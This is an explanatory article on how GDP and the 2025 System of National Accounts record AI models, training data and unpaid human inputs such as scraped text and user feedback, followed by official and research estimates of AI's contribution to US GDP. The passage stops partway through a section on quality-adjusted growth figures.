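# Measuring AI's economic contribution when its inputs come from unpaid human work

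## What do GDP and productivity statistics count, and which inputs to AI are unpaid?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the standard measure of how much a country produces in a quarter or a year. Statisticians compile it as part of the national accounts, which record a country's production, income, spending and wealth. They build these accounts mainly from records of things bought and sold. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) buy chips, electricity, buildings and engineers' time, but they also use a great deal that they do not buy. The text from which a chatbot learns to write came from journalists, novelists, programmers and people answering strangers' questions online, and most of them received nothing from the developer. *Unpaid inputs* are text, code, behaviour or feedback that an AI developer uses without paying the person who made it.

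Whether the missing payment affects economic statistics depends on a few accounting rules, which countries take from an international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The UN Statistical Commission adopted the latest edition, the 2025 SNA, in March 2025. According to the United Nations, it keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition, so older national handbooks still explain the fundamentals well.

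### Value added and capital

Suppose a miller sells flour to a baker for $40, and the baker turns it into bread that sells for $100. Adding the two sales gives $140, but this counts the flour twice, because the price of the bread already includes it. Statisticians avoid the double count by crediting each producer with its value added, which is its output minus the goods and services it used up. If we ignore the cost of the grain, the miller added $40 and the baker $60. GDP is the sum of value added across all producers in the country, apart from an adjustment for taxes and subsidies on products.

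The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) describes three ways to reach the same GDP total: adding up sales to final users, adding up the incomes and other costs of production, or adding up the value added at each stage of production. The income method is relevant to AI because any revenue a firm does not pay to its suppliers becomes wages, profits or taxes, all of which count as value added.

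The baker also needs an oven. The baker uses up flour within the year, so statisticians treat it as an intermediate input and subtract its cost. An oven lasts for many years, so buying one is capital formation, which means buying or producing assets that a firm will use in production for more than a year. Capital formation counts as final output, so spending on the oven adds to GDP directly, while spending on flour is counted only as part of the price of the bread.

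The Cambridge economist Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, saw no real difference between the two, since making bread also wears out machinery, only more slowly. He wanted this wear deducted. GDP is "gross" because statisticians do not deduct it. A 2024 draft of the United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 SNA describes net measures as conceptually superior and encourages countries to publish them alongside GDP.

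GDP can include assets that are not physical and are never sold. American statisticians have treated software as capital since 1999, and research and development and artistic originals since 2013. When a firm's engineers write software for the firm to use for years, statisticians call it own-account production. Because the software isn't sold, they often value it by the sum of costs, which is what the firm spent to make it. A developer that pays its engineers $50 million to write such software therefore raises GDP by about that amount. Inputs the firm got for free add nothing to the sum.

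### The production boundary and the housekeeper

Many useful activities do not belong in GDP, so national accounts use a production boundary to separate activities that count as production from those that do not. Under the United Nations draft, production is an activity that a person or organisation controls and takes responsibility for, and that uses labour and assets to turn inputs into outputs. One party must be able to supply those outputs to another. Sleeping is not production because nobody can do it for someone else. Rainfall is not production either, even if a country's farms depend on it, because nobody controls it. The growth of fish counts as production in a fish farm but not in the open sea.

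Housework passes this test, since anyone with the money can hire a cook, but statisticians leave most of it out. In Pigou's best-known example, the national dividend (his term for national income) falls when a man marries his housekeeper. If he had paid her $30,000 a year and she does the same cooking and cleaning without pay after the wedding, $30,000 of output and income drops out of the accounts.

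Some of Pigou's other examples are closer to unpaid work on the internet than the housekeeper is. The work of Sunday school teachers, unpaid organisers and scientists who experimented for the love of it added nothing to the national dividend, or much less than it was worth. It would have counted if they had agreed to pay one another salaries. When Parliament voted to pay its members, the dividend rose by about £250,000.

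He kept the line anyway, because he argued that any definition narrower than the whole annual flow of goods and services would produce similar paradoxes, and a definition that wide would mean giving up money as the measure. He therefore followed the British income tax authorities and counted everything that people buy with money income, plus the services of a house whose owner lives in it. He called the compromise unsatisfactory but said that nothing better seemed available.

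Modern statisticians defend much the same compromise with more specific reasons. The United Nations draft includes goods that people make for themselves, because a household that grows vegetables can decide after the harvest whether to eat or sell them. It excludes services such as cooking dinner, because the household has decided to eat the meal before cooking it. Large estimated values for these household services would also obscure the figures that people use to follow inflation and slumps. And if unpaid housework counted as production, everyone who did it would be classed as self-employed, and unemployment would be almost impossible by definition.

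The draft still describes this work as productive in an economic sense and treats its absence as a significant limitation when people use GDP to judge well-being. The reasons for excluding it concern a family consuming its own services, and they apply poorly to an encyclopedia article that a volunteer writes for strangers. CISSTAT's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, a glossary entry from the statistical committee of the Commonwealth of Independent States, counts all goods and services supplied to anyone other than their producer as production. By convention, it leaves out knowledge products, such as software or writing, that households make for their own use. Read literally, this definition seems to put the volunteer's article inside the boundary.

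European rules count volunteer work that produces a good, such as a church building, but leave out volunteer services such as cleaning. User-generated content is the text, images, video, code and comments that people post online without pay. For the United States, *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) describes it as an amateur activity "unambiguously outside the scope" of traditional GDP and productivity measurement. The 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA) has detailed rules for user-generated content, data and AI models.

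### Values for things nobody sold

GDP includes some things that nobody pays for. Where no money changes hands, statisticians often enter an estimated value, called an imputation. Housing is the standard example. A tenant's rent is a payment for shelter, and it counts toward GDP. If the tenant buys the house and stays, the shelter is the same but the rent stops. To keep GDP from falling whenever this happens, the Bureau of Economic Analysis treats homeowners as businesses that pay rent to themselves. It values the shelter at the income the owner could have earned by renting out the house.

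The imputed rent of owner-occupied housing is the largest imputation in the American national accounts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Imputed rental of owner-occupied housing* (2023) put it at about $2.02 trillion for 2022. The imputation works tolerably well because many similar houses are rented, and their rents supply a price.

Banking needs a less obvious imputation. A bank may charge nothing for running a current account and pay the depositor very little interest. The Bureau of Economic Analysis treats the depositor as giving up interest in exchange for banking services. It values the depositor's services by the gap between the interest the bank pays and what the same money would have earned in safe government securities. The United Nations draft stresses that the transactions behind such estimates are real: "It is the value, not the transaction that is 'imputed'." A zero price alone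 therefore does not keep a service out of GDP.

Countries can record work that stays outside the boundary in an extended account (or satellite account), a supplementary account that widens the standard definitions and leaves official GDP unchanged. The draft encourages countries to compile extended accounts for unpaid household service work, and others that treat human capital, people's knowledge and skills, as an asset. In a country that did so, the housekeeper's work would move from GDP into an extended account when she married, and the total of the two would still include it.

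### Quantities and productivity

A rise in GDP can come from more goods or from higher prices. Statisticians separate the two with a deflator, a price index for the product. If a bakery's sales rise from $100 to $110 and bread prices rise by 10 percent, the bakery has sold no more bread than before.

A chatbot subscription may cost $20 a month this year and next while the model behind it becomes much better. Ideally, statisticians would record this as a fall in the price of a given quality of service, and hence a rise in quantity. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, doubt that standard deflators capture this. They point out that many AI systems improve through continued use, user feedback and further training, with no matching change in price. A customer who corrects a chatbot's mistake may therefore help improve the product without changing any official figure.

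Productivity statistics compare the quantity of output with the quantity of inputs. The broadest is total factor productivity (TFP). Its growth is the part of output growth that growth in the measured inputs does not explain. To calculate it, statisticians weight the growth of each input (hours of labour, the services of machines and software, materials) by its share of costs, then subtract the total from output growth. If output grows by 5 percent and the weighted inputs by 3 percent, TFP grows by 2 percent.

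Some of that 2 percent is usually technical progress, but TFP is a residual, so it also includes the effects of whatever statisticians failed to measure. In the United Nations draft, the preferred measure of labour is total hours worked in each industry. The AI industry's hours don't include the evenings a programmer spent answering questions on a public forum, and because the AI developer paid nothing for that work, it has no cost share by which to weight it.

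### Where people come into a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which word fragment is likely to come next. Developers build one in stages, and people contribute to each stage.

The longest stage is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous amount of text and runs it through a network of adjustable numbers. The network predicts the next fragment of each passage, and training adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. After trillions of words, the numbers encode a good deal of grammar, fact and style.

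*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) describes training text that comes from books, academic papers, code, social media and many other sources. Developers have collected most of it from the public web at virtually no cost, and Kandpal and Raffel know of no payment to the people who wrote that web text. However, The Atlantic, Reuters, the academic publisher Wiley and the discussion site Reddit have signed licensing agreements with developers. These agreements pay the company that controls the text, and the writer may receive nothing.

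A pretrained model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on human judgments. People write examples of good answers, or read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones people wrote or preferred. Much of this annotation is paid. Kandpal and Raffel cite rates from about $1 to $50 an hour across many kinds of machine-learning tasks, a range that reflects differences in wages around the world as well as the difficulty of the work. Developers also train models on mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. People contribute to this training by writing the problems and the checks.

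People continue to contribute after a model is released to customers. They type prompts, rephrase questions after an unsatisfactory answer, abandon conversations, or copy a piece of code and leave. Some press a thumbs-down button or explain what went wrong. Where the terms of service and the user's settings allow it, a developer can use these records to train the next version. Occasionally, projects ask people directly to contribute data. WildChat users agreed to let researchers collect their conversations with a chatbot, and volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice record and check speech samples.

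### Four kinds of unpaid contribution

These contributions differ in what people did and in what the accounts recorded at the time. The table includes paid annotation for contrast.

| Contribution | Examples | Main point of entry | Payment to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused paid work | Journalism, books, company code | Pretraining | Paid when first made; nothing from the developer |
| Never-paid work | Forum answers, Wikipedia articles, volunteer code | Pretraining | None |
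| Observed behaviour | Clicks, prompts, abandoned chats | Use by customers | None |
| Active unpaid feedback | Ratings, corrections | Use by customers | None |
| *Paid annotation* | Model answers, comparisons of answers | Training on human judgments | Wage or piece rate |

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Open-source code is reused paid work if a company paid a programmer to write it, even when it sits in the same repository as a volunteer's code. A Reddit post is never-paid work whether or not Reddit has sold a licence to it, but the licence adds a payment to the accounts that ordinary web scraping does not.

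When AI developers reuse paid work, the statistics may count it twice. If a newspaper paid a reporter to write a story, her wage was part of the newspaper's value added that year. Pigou's rule was that a service already counted in the piano or loaf it helped to make must not be counted again separately. But text, unlike flour, is non-rival, meaning that many people can use it at once without using it up, so the newspaper still has its story after a developer copies it. Pigou's examples therefore do little to settle whether a second use of the story is a new contribution to production or one already counted.

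Work that was never paid for was never recorded in the national accounts, so the people who did it are in roughly the same position as the Sunday school teachers. Observed behaviour is harder to classify because the person was not trying to make anything for the developer. Someone who rephrases a question wants an answer, and the useful record is a by-product. That may make the record more like rainfall, which nobody works to produce, than like housework. The developer's work to collect the record and make it usable is paid.

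Active feedback is the unpaid input most like the housekeeper's marriage, because other people do almost the same task for a wage. Imagine a developer that pays annotators $1 million a year to compare answers, then stops paying them and adds two buttons to its product so that customers do the comparing for free. When the housekeeper's wage stops, no payment remains from which a statistician could infer the cooking, because the couple eat their dinners at home. The developer, however, still sells subscriptions, their price still enters GDP, and the $1 million may reappear as profit. This raises the question of what, if anything, is missing from the accounts when a developer pays nothing for an input.

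## How do the 2025 international rules record AI models, training data and users' content?

Most of the rules for recording inputs that a developer pays nothing for are in one chapter of the 2025 SNA, the United Nations' *Digitalisation* (2025).

A late draft of that chapter, the United Nations' *Chapter 22*, still shows its editors' tracked changes. The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* proposed further edits. These tidy the definitions of data and databases and add a few words on generative AI, but they do not change the draft's rules on consent, users' content and volunteers. The adopted wording may still differ from the draft in small ways. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) is a pre-edited version that a final one will replace.

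### AI models as software

The draft defines artificial intelligence as the capability of a program, or of a system that a program controls, to recognise, reason, communicate and predict in ways that emulate people. The United Nations classifies an AI system as a special type of software, in the class "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems". The draft encourages countries to show AI as a separate "of which" line within that class but does not require this, so a statistical office can presumably follow the standard without publishing a figure for AI.

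Most AI systems also contain data, and some contain hardware. The drafters still classified them under software because software controls the whole system. Equipment with built-in AI, such as a warehouse robot, is still classified as equipment.

A developer that trains a model and uses it for several years has produced an asset on its own account. If it keeps the model and sells only access, statisticians would normally value the asset by adding up the costs of producing it, including engineers' wages, electricity and rented computing. A business that buys a month's access has bought a service, which counts as an intermediate input. If it takes a licence for more than a year, it has acquired a software asset of its own.

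### Data as an asset

The treatment of data is a bigger change. As Singh (2025) explains, the 2008 SNA recognised databases as produced assets but left out the information in them. If a supermarket paid programmers to design a database of its customers' purchases, that spending counted as investment, but the money it spent on gathering the purchase records counted as a running cost. As Mitchell (2023) points out, digital technology was making such records much easier and cheaper to collect, and business models were being built around them. Few of the changes in the 2025 edition affect GDP much, but a United Nations background note lists the recognition of data among those that may.

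The draft defines data as "information content that is produced by accessing and observing phenomena" and then recorded and stored in digital form. The information must bring its owner an economic benefit when the owner uses it in production. This definition excludes paper archives, as well as logs that accumulate as a by-product of a firm's operations and bring it no direct benefit.

In the draft, *observable phenomena* are the facts, behaviours and characteristics that the producer observes, such as the temperature at noon or the route a shopper takes through a store. These are not products, because production starts when someone measures the temperature or tracks the shopper and stores the result. The value of the data therefore comes from the work of observing and recording.

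Firms make most of their data for themselves, and statisticians value it by what it cost to produce. The United Nations includes the cost of planning what to collect, getting access to what will be observed, and collecting and recording the information. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on downloading and storing web text that it will use for years, and none of this spending already counts as software or research. The 2025 rules record the developer as producing $10 million of capital, so GDP is $10 million higher than under the 2008 rules, which would have recorded no data asset.

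If the developer had also paid $30 million to the people who wrote the text, the accounts would have recorded the same files as a $40 million asset, even though the files would be no more useful for training a model.

Short-lived data counts as an intermediate input, not as capital. For example, an advertising platform might use someone's browsing records from this morning this afternoon, and their value is already part of the price of the advertising. Firms often cannot separate their spending on short-lived data from their spending on data that lasts. In that case, the drafters allow statisticians to count all of it as investment and assume that the combined asset wears out quickly. The drafters accept that this overstates value added somewhat.

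### Why payment for consent is rent

Platforms usually collect data on their users, who agree to this when they accept the terms of service. The United Nations does not count this agreement as production. The decision fits the general definition of production, since ticking a box takes almost no work and most of the behaviour the platform then records would have happened anyway.

The drafters therefore classify money that a user receives for agreeing as rent, which is a distribution of income, and not as payment for a service. In national accounts, rent is normally what someone pays to use an asset that nobody produced, such as land. The drafters acknowledge that the label fits awkwardly, because a person's right to privacy is not an asset that statisticians can record on a balance sheet. They chose rent because they had ruled out a service and still had to classify the payment.

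Treating a payment for data as rent rather than as payment for a service affects who gets credit for production. Suppose a developer pays its users $1 million for permission to record their conversations, and the records will be useful for years. The payment is part of the cost of the data, so the data asset is valued at $1 million more and GDP rises by $1 million. Because the payment is rent, statisticians credit the $1 million to the developer as value added, then record it as income passing to the users. If the payment were for a service, GDP would rise by the same amount, but statisticians would credit the value added to the users.

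The drafters make one exception, for platform users who are paid for specific actions that help the platform collect and record data about them. These users do supply a service, but the drafters thought such cases too rare to be worth distinguishing in practice. This may be right for social media, but paying people to write and compare answers is a normal stage of AI development, and those people are plainly selling their labour.

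The exception also gives some guidance on feedback. A user who presses the thumbs-down button and explains what was wrong has carried out a specific action, while one who abandons a chat has only let the developer watch. If the developer paid for the explained thumbs-down, the payment would look much more like a fee for a service than like rent. The draft has no rule for the same action without pay. Its closest rule, on unpaid content, excludes the action.

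### Training data and learning from use

The developer in the example now has two assets, a collection of text and a model trained on it. The United Nations wants statisticians to record the value of training data separately from the value of the AI software, because the data could have several uses. A developer can train several models on the same cleaned copy of the public web, and the cost of that copy shouldn't be counted in the value of each model.

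The draft makes an exception for data that a developer assembles solely as a step in making one AI program and cannot use again. Statisticians who value the program by its costs may include the cost of that data in the program's value. But a United Nations handbook on measuring data recommends separating out the value of capitalised data, however much the final product depends on it. A country that followed the handbook would record more investment in data and less in software than one that used the exception. Total investment should be the same as long as neither country counts the cost twice.

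Most assets lose value as they age, but a program that can learn may improve as people use it. The United Nations' 2025 rules do not count this improvement as capital formation. They describe the exclusion as pragmatic, since the cost of such learning is likely to be small. Statisticians may instead assume that the program lasts longer, so that its recorded value falls more slowly.

Learning from use costs developers little, partly because users do not charge for their corrections. If customers correct a program's mistakes a million times, and a paid annotator would have charged 50 cents per correction, the developer has received for free what would otherwise have cost it $500,000. A rule based on the developer's own costs cannot count this contribution. Giving the program a longer service life is a poor substitute, because that slows the depreciation of the original investment but adds nothing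 to investment in the year when customers made the corrections.

The accounts record more when a developer trains its next version on stored conversations. The draft treats spending on collecting users' data for such updates as investment in data, and the engineers' work on a new version that will last counts as investment in software. The accounts still have no entry for the time users spent on the conversations.

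### Unpaid content and the presumption of leisure

People post videos, pictures and text on free platforms for fun and for money. Under the United Nations draft, creating content for leisure is outside the production boundary, and statisticians assume that unpaid content was created for leisure. A creator who receives money from a platform or an advertiser may count as a small household business that sells a service.

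If a nurse makes videos about dressing wounds for a year and then joins the platform's scheme for sharing advertising revenue, the accounts treat her as a hobbyist before she joins and as a business afterwards, even though her videos stay the same. This reverses Pigou's example of the housekeeper whose work drops out of national income when she marries her employer. The presumption is practical, since statisticians can observe payments but not motives, but it is a weak description of why people write online. Some programmers, for example, answer strangers' questions in the hope that an employer will notice. The drafters accept that free software can enhance its developer's reputation, but they make no similar allowance for the author of a free answer.

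The drafters give another reason for leaving out unpaid content. A platform gains from its users' posts, which attract other users, help it sell advertising and add to its data. The drafters call this a positive externality, a benefit to someone that no price reflects, and say that such externalities often arise when producers deal with their customers. Diners, for example, make a restaurant look inviting by filling it, but they are not considered its workers. The platform's gain therefore does not show that the people who post have produced a service for it.

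The standard accounts include some of the exchange between a platform and its users. Statisticians may count the platform's spending on serving people who post as part of its investment in data. Countries can also compile an extended account that treats posts as a service to the platform.

### Writers who were never customers

This reasoning concerns companies that serve the people who post. The draft's passages on users' content and on AI do not cover developers that copy text from other people's websites. Someone who has written a gardening blog since 2009 may never have used the chatbot trained on it, and the developer has provided nothing in return.

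The drafters' conclusion might still hold, because externalities can also arise between parties other than firms and their customers. For example, an orchard gains when a neighbour's bees pollinate its trees, and statisticians record the apples and the honey but not the pollination. The blogger seems to be in the same position as the beekeeper.

But almond growers in California rent hives, which makes pollination a priced service and part of somebody's output. The bees do the same work whether or not anyone pays for it. When the drafters call a benefit an externality, they mean that nobody paid for it, which tells us little about how much the bees or the bloggers contributed. Publishers and discussion sites have already sold AI developers access to text, so some writing has a price too.

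The lack of a payment affects the measured value of an AI developer's data and models more than its measured sales. The drafters argue that free products do not cause a platform's total output to be undermeasured, because its revenue from other products covers the cost of the free ones. A similar argument works for the developer's sales. If customers pay $20 a month for a chatbot trained on the gardening blog, GDP includes the $20 whether or not the blogger was paid. The argument doesn't work for the developer's data and models. Statisticians value these by cost, so those made from free text appear smaller than identical ones made from purchased text.

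Valuing data by what it cost can give the same text a lower value in one company's accounts than in another's. Suppose a forum spends $5 million a year on running a free service for the people who answer questions there, and statisticians count $2 million of this as investment in data. An AI developer spends $10,000 downloading all the answers. The copy adds only $10,000 to the developer's data asset, even though the developer may earn more from the answers than the forum ever did.

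It is also unclear whether an essay is an observable phenomenon. The term fits clicks and temperatures, which nobody sets out to produce, better than it fits an essay, which someone worked to write. If the writer was a volunteer, the developer's data asset depends on work that statisticians have never counted as either a phenomenon or a product.

### Wikis and open-source software

Volunteers write most of the articles on public wikis such as Wikipedia, which belongs to a nonprofit organisation. Because nobody buys the articles, statisticians value the wiki's output by its cost of production, mainly staff and computers. The United Nations acknowledges that this cost may be modest compared with the number of visits or the scale of the content, since volunteers may do much of the work. It places the volunteers' work outside the production boundary and suggests an extended account for countries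 that want to measure it.

This excludes a volunteer's encyclopedia article, which CISSTAT's general definition seemed to include. The article cannot count as a good, as a church built by volunteers does under European rules, because the drafters group knowledge products such as software and data with services, though they acknowledge that these products have some characteristics of goods. An article, like a church, lasts for years after the volunteers finish their work. Its exclusion is a convention, and a slightly different one would have included it.

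The treatment of open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify, depends on who wrote it. Companies, universities and governments produce most of it, according to the drafters, and general estimates of software investment include the wages they pay their programmers. Software that a company writes and gives away can still be its asset, because the company took on the risk of making it and expects some benefit, such as sales of training and support. An independent programmer who writes open-source software for commercial purposes counts as a household business investing in software, while a volunteer who writes it is outside the boundary.

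The rules also require statisticians to value free software from governments and nonprofits at its cost of production, even if a competing commercial program with similar capabilities has a known price.

### The four kinds of contribution under these rules

The table shows how the rules apply to the four kinds of unpaid contribution. The last column shows how statisticians would probably classify a payment if the developer made one. The classification for scraped text is partly extrapolated, because the draft's rules concern platforms.

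| Contribution | Entry when people make it | Entry when a developer uses it unpaid | Likely entry if the developer paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused paid work | The writer's pay and the publisher's output | The developer's collection costs | A sale by the publisher or writer |
| Never-paid work | The host's costs; nothing for the writer | The developer's collection costs | A service from the writer, or a sale by the site |
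| Observed behaviour | Nothing for the user | The developer's recording costs | Rent to the user |
| Active unpaid feedback | Nothing for the user | The developer's costs of gathering and storing it | A service from the user |

When a developer reuses paid work without paying for it, only a licence fee is missing from the accounts. Suppose a newspaper paid a reporter $500 for a story in 2019. That $500 was part of value added in 2019, and the developer's copying doesn't remove it. If the developer paid the newspaper $5 to train on the story, the newspaper's output would rise by $5, but the effect on GDP would depend on how the developer used the text. If the text went into a data asset or a model that lasts for years, investment and GDP would both rise by $5. If the developer used it up within the year and the developer's sales stayed the same, the newspaper's value added would rise by $5,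 the developer's would fall by $5, and GDP would not change.

Under the draft, whether a data licence counts as an asset or a service depends on its terms. Someone who buys a copy of long-lived data with general rights to use it in production for more than a year has bought an asset. A non-exclusive right to use a copy for a limited or specific purpose is generally a service. A licence to train models may well be a service, but its cost can still be included in the value of the developer's own data asset or model.

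The accounts record neither a licence fee for the volunteer's forum answer nor the original work of writing it. If a developer paid the volunteer $5 for the answer today, statisticians could record a $5 service, but the volunteer's work one evening in 2015 would remain unrecorded. If the developer paid the forum instead, the $5 would be the forum's output.

### Writers in other countries

GDP covers the production of one country's residents, and much of the text used to train a language model comes from other countries. When a developer buys text from abroad, the purchase is an import. The United Nations draft already applies this to paid creators, treating a sale to a company in another country as an export of a service.

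The same would have to hold for an imputed purchase. Suppose American statisticians recorded an American developer's use of a Polish blogger's writing as a $100 purchase and counted the result as investment. American investment and imports would each rise by $100, and because GDP subtracts imports, American GDP would not change. The $100 would belong in Poland's exports and GDP. If the blogger lived in Ohio instead, American GDP would rise by $100. An estimate of what all the world's writers contributed to American models therefore doesn't measure what is missing from American GDP.

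If the developer instead paid Polish users $100 for permission to record their chats, and the records lasted for years, the payment would be rent. Rent is income, not a purchase of services, so no import would offset the investment. American GDP would rise by $100, and the money would then leave the country as income paid to foreigners. Which country's GDP includes a payment can therefore depend on whether statisticians classify it as rent or as payment for a service.

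Finding out where a writer lives is often difficult. For complex open-source software with authors in several countries, the drafters let statisticians either divide the investment among the countries where the work was done or assign it all to the country of the software's owner. Neither approach helps much with an anonymous forum post, which may have no recorded location and no owner who paid for it.

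### When countries will adopt the rules

The new standard is not binding. *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), a UN Economic and Social Council resolution of 10 June, recommends that member states consider the 2025 SNA the international standard for their accounts. *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7* (Harper and Bese Goksu, 2025), which the UN Statistical Commission endorsed, sets 2029–2030 as the implementation target for all countries. *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7* (Sanchez-Munez, 2026), an International Monetary Fund presentation, keeps the same target. European Union countries will probably start publishing on the new basis in 2029.

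Some countries have not yet moved to the 2008 edition. Countries without enough money or staff may introduce the 2025 changes in stages, although Harper and Bese Goksu warn that these countries' accounts would then keep changing for some time. GDP levels will be harder to compare while only some countries have switched, but Harper and Bese Goksu expect growth rates to stay broadly similar. They also encourage countries to recalculate earlier years under the new rules where they can, so data that firms collected long before 2029 may eventually appear as investment.

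The United States currently records AI under older categories. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, write in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* that they do not view AI itself as an asset type. The research behind AI counts as investment in research and development, and programs that contain AI count as investment in software. The tables the Bureau uses to compile GDP by industry do not separate AI software from other software.

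Highfill and colleagues illustrate this with worked examples. In one, a telecommunications company pays a software firm $100 for an AI customer-service program, and the $100 enters GDP as investment in software. In another, the company develops a similar program itself, with $50 of research and $50 of programming, and GDP again rises by $100. In the last example, a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and then sells a custom program for $100. The $25 is an intermediate input. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 is the AI company's value added and $75 is the software firm's. If the code generator made the software firm's programmers faster, the gain should appear in the firm's profits, where statisticians cannot separate it from other profit.

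None of these examples has a line for training data. The Bureau has started work on one as part of the move to the 2025 standard. *Toward Economics Statistics On* describes the Bureau's proposed method for treating as an asset the data that firms produce for their own use.

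## How much AI activity do official figures show?

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Faster investment growth was a large part of the reason. Some of that investment went into AI, but no official figure shows how much.

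### Where AI sits in the accounts

The BEA's most detailed tables list thousands of products, but no category covers AI alone. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the tables are detailed enough to separate three types of circular saw blade for cutting wood. AI software, chips and research are each grouped with products unrelated to AI.

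The table below shows where official figures record the main parts of AI activity. Most of its examples come from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), an accounting study by economists at the Bank of Italy.

| Activity | Category in the accounts | Part of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | Private structures | Investment |
| Buying servers with AI chips | Computers and peripheral equipment | Investment, minus imports |
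| Writing AI software for long-term use | Software | Investment |
| Training a new model on a rented cloud | Research and development | Investment |
| A consumer's chatbot subscription | Other consumer services | Consumption |
| A foreign firm's use of an American data centre | Computer services | Exports |
| A company's chatbot subscription | Intermediate input | Part of the price of what the company sells |

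Company reports do not separate AI from other spending well either. Economists often use the capital spending of the largest technology firms as a proxy for AI investment, but that spending includes warehouses built by Amazon, consistently the biggest spender. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026).

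The BEA could bring the parts of AI activity together in an extended account. Its economists would choose the relevant products, estimate the AI share of each, and work out the value added and employment behind those shares. Estimating the AI shares is the difficult step, and Highfill and colleagues expect it to require private data or the published accounts of firms such as Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Government agencies do not yet collect prices for AI products.

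In June 2026 the BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced that the bureau would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. They are meant to cover activities including data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. In late November the BEA still listed them as planned. It now calls the subject "super intelligence" because a presidential order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

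The Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, but in November 2025 it broadened the question to any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows that the share of firms with at least 250 employees answering yes rose from about 13 percent in September 2025 to 40.7 percent in October 2026. Nobody can tell how much of that rise comes from the new wording.

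### Investment and imports

Most estimates of AI's contribution to GDP start with investment and then subtract imports. The subtraction removes equipment made abroad from the investment figure. It does not mean that imports harm American production.

Carpinelli and colleagues find that investment in information technology contributed more than 1 percentage point to annualised GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 before the subtraction, and almost 0.3 points after it. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. US consumer spending added 1.7 and 2.4 points in those two quarters, so claims that AI investment was producing nearly all US growth were wrong.

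Soto and colleagues built a similar series at the Federal Reserve. They add up software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, and adjust for trade in computers and parts. Each category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its annualised growth after inflation. If computers make up 1 percent of GDP and spending on them rises by 10 percent in a quarter, or about 40 percent at an annual rate, they contribute about 0.4 percentage points. Some imported computers go to households, so they multiply the trade figures by the share of capital goods in total trade in capital and consumer goods.

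Axios reported in *AI's hidden boost* (2026) that spending in these categories added 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, but net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the contribution was 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 for imports, while the economy grew at 2.1 percent. These figures are best read as the contribution of computing in general, because they include ordinary office computers, all business software and electrical equipment for factories. They also leave out the networking equipment in data centres.

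An accounting contribution also does not show how large the economy would have been without the boom. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate this. He finds that the data centre buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent when the accompanying rise in share prices is included. The model includes effects that the accounting leaves out, such as higher interest rates that discourage house building. Furman presents the estimate as the result of one model, and it leaves out any gain in productivity from using AI.

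AI adds to GDP first through investment and then through the services that data centres sell. Carpinelli and colleagues add up the value added of three technology industries and get contributions of 0.5 and 0.7 points for the first two quarters of 2025, somewhat more than from investment net of imports. They calculate that a rack of AI servers costing about $4.5 million to install rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and conclude that sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment did. This assumes that final users buy a large share of the services, for which they have no data.

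### An estimate of "AI GDP"

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to measure AI production as a whole. They imagine that every American data centre and AI laboratory stands on an island that buys labour and electricity from the mainland. The island's GDP, which they call "AI GDP", is what it produces minus what it buys in.

The estimate converts the electricity that AI data centres use into hours of work by each type of chip, then multiplies the hours by the chips' rental prices. This gives computing worth $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The estimate assumes that developers use half of the computing for training and research and half for inference, which means running finished models for users. It then adds 50 percent to the inference half to estimate what AI services sell for.

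For 2025 this comes to $110 billion of training and research and $164 billion of services. Subtracting $23 billion for electricity and labour gives an estimate of about $250 billion, which is similar to the revenue of America's scheduled passenger airlines and a little under 1 percent of the country's GDP. The even split of computing is a guess, but it has little effect on the total. If two-thirds of the computing had gone to inference, the same method would give about $265 billion.

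The estimate puts the paid activity in one figure, which gives a useful comparison for unpaid inputs. It also includes the computing behind free chatbots, which sales figures miss. But the island pays nothing for the text it trains on, so the estimate subtracts nothing for the work of the people who wrote it. If developers had paid American writers $10 billion in 2025, and the estimates of computing and sales had stayed the same, AI GDP would have been $10 billion lower and the mainland's GDP $10 billion higher. Korinek and McKelvey define AI GDP as value that comes from AI computation and not from human brainpower, but their figure cannot separate the two when the brainpower was unpaid.

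### Why the quality-adjusted figures are so much larger

In current dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in both 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for quality, Korinek and McKelvey put its growth at about 2,600 percent a year.

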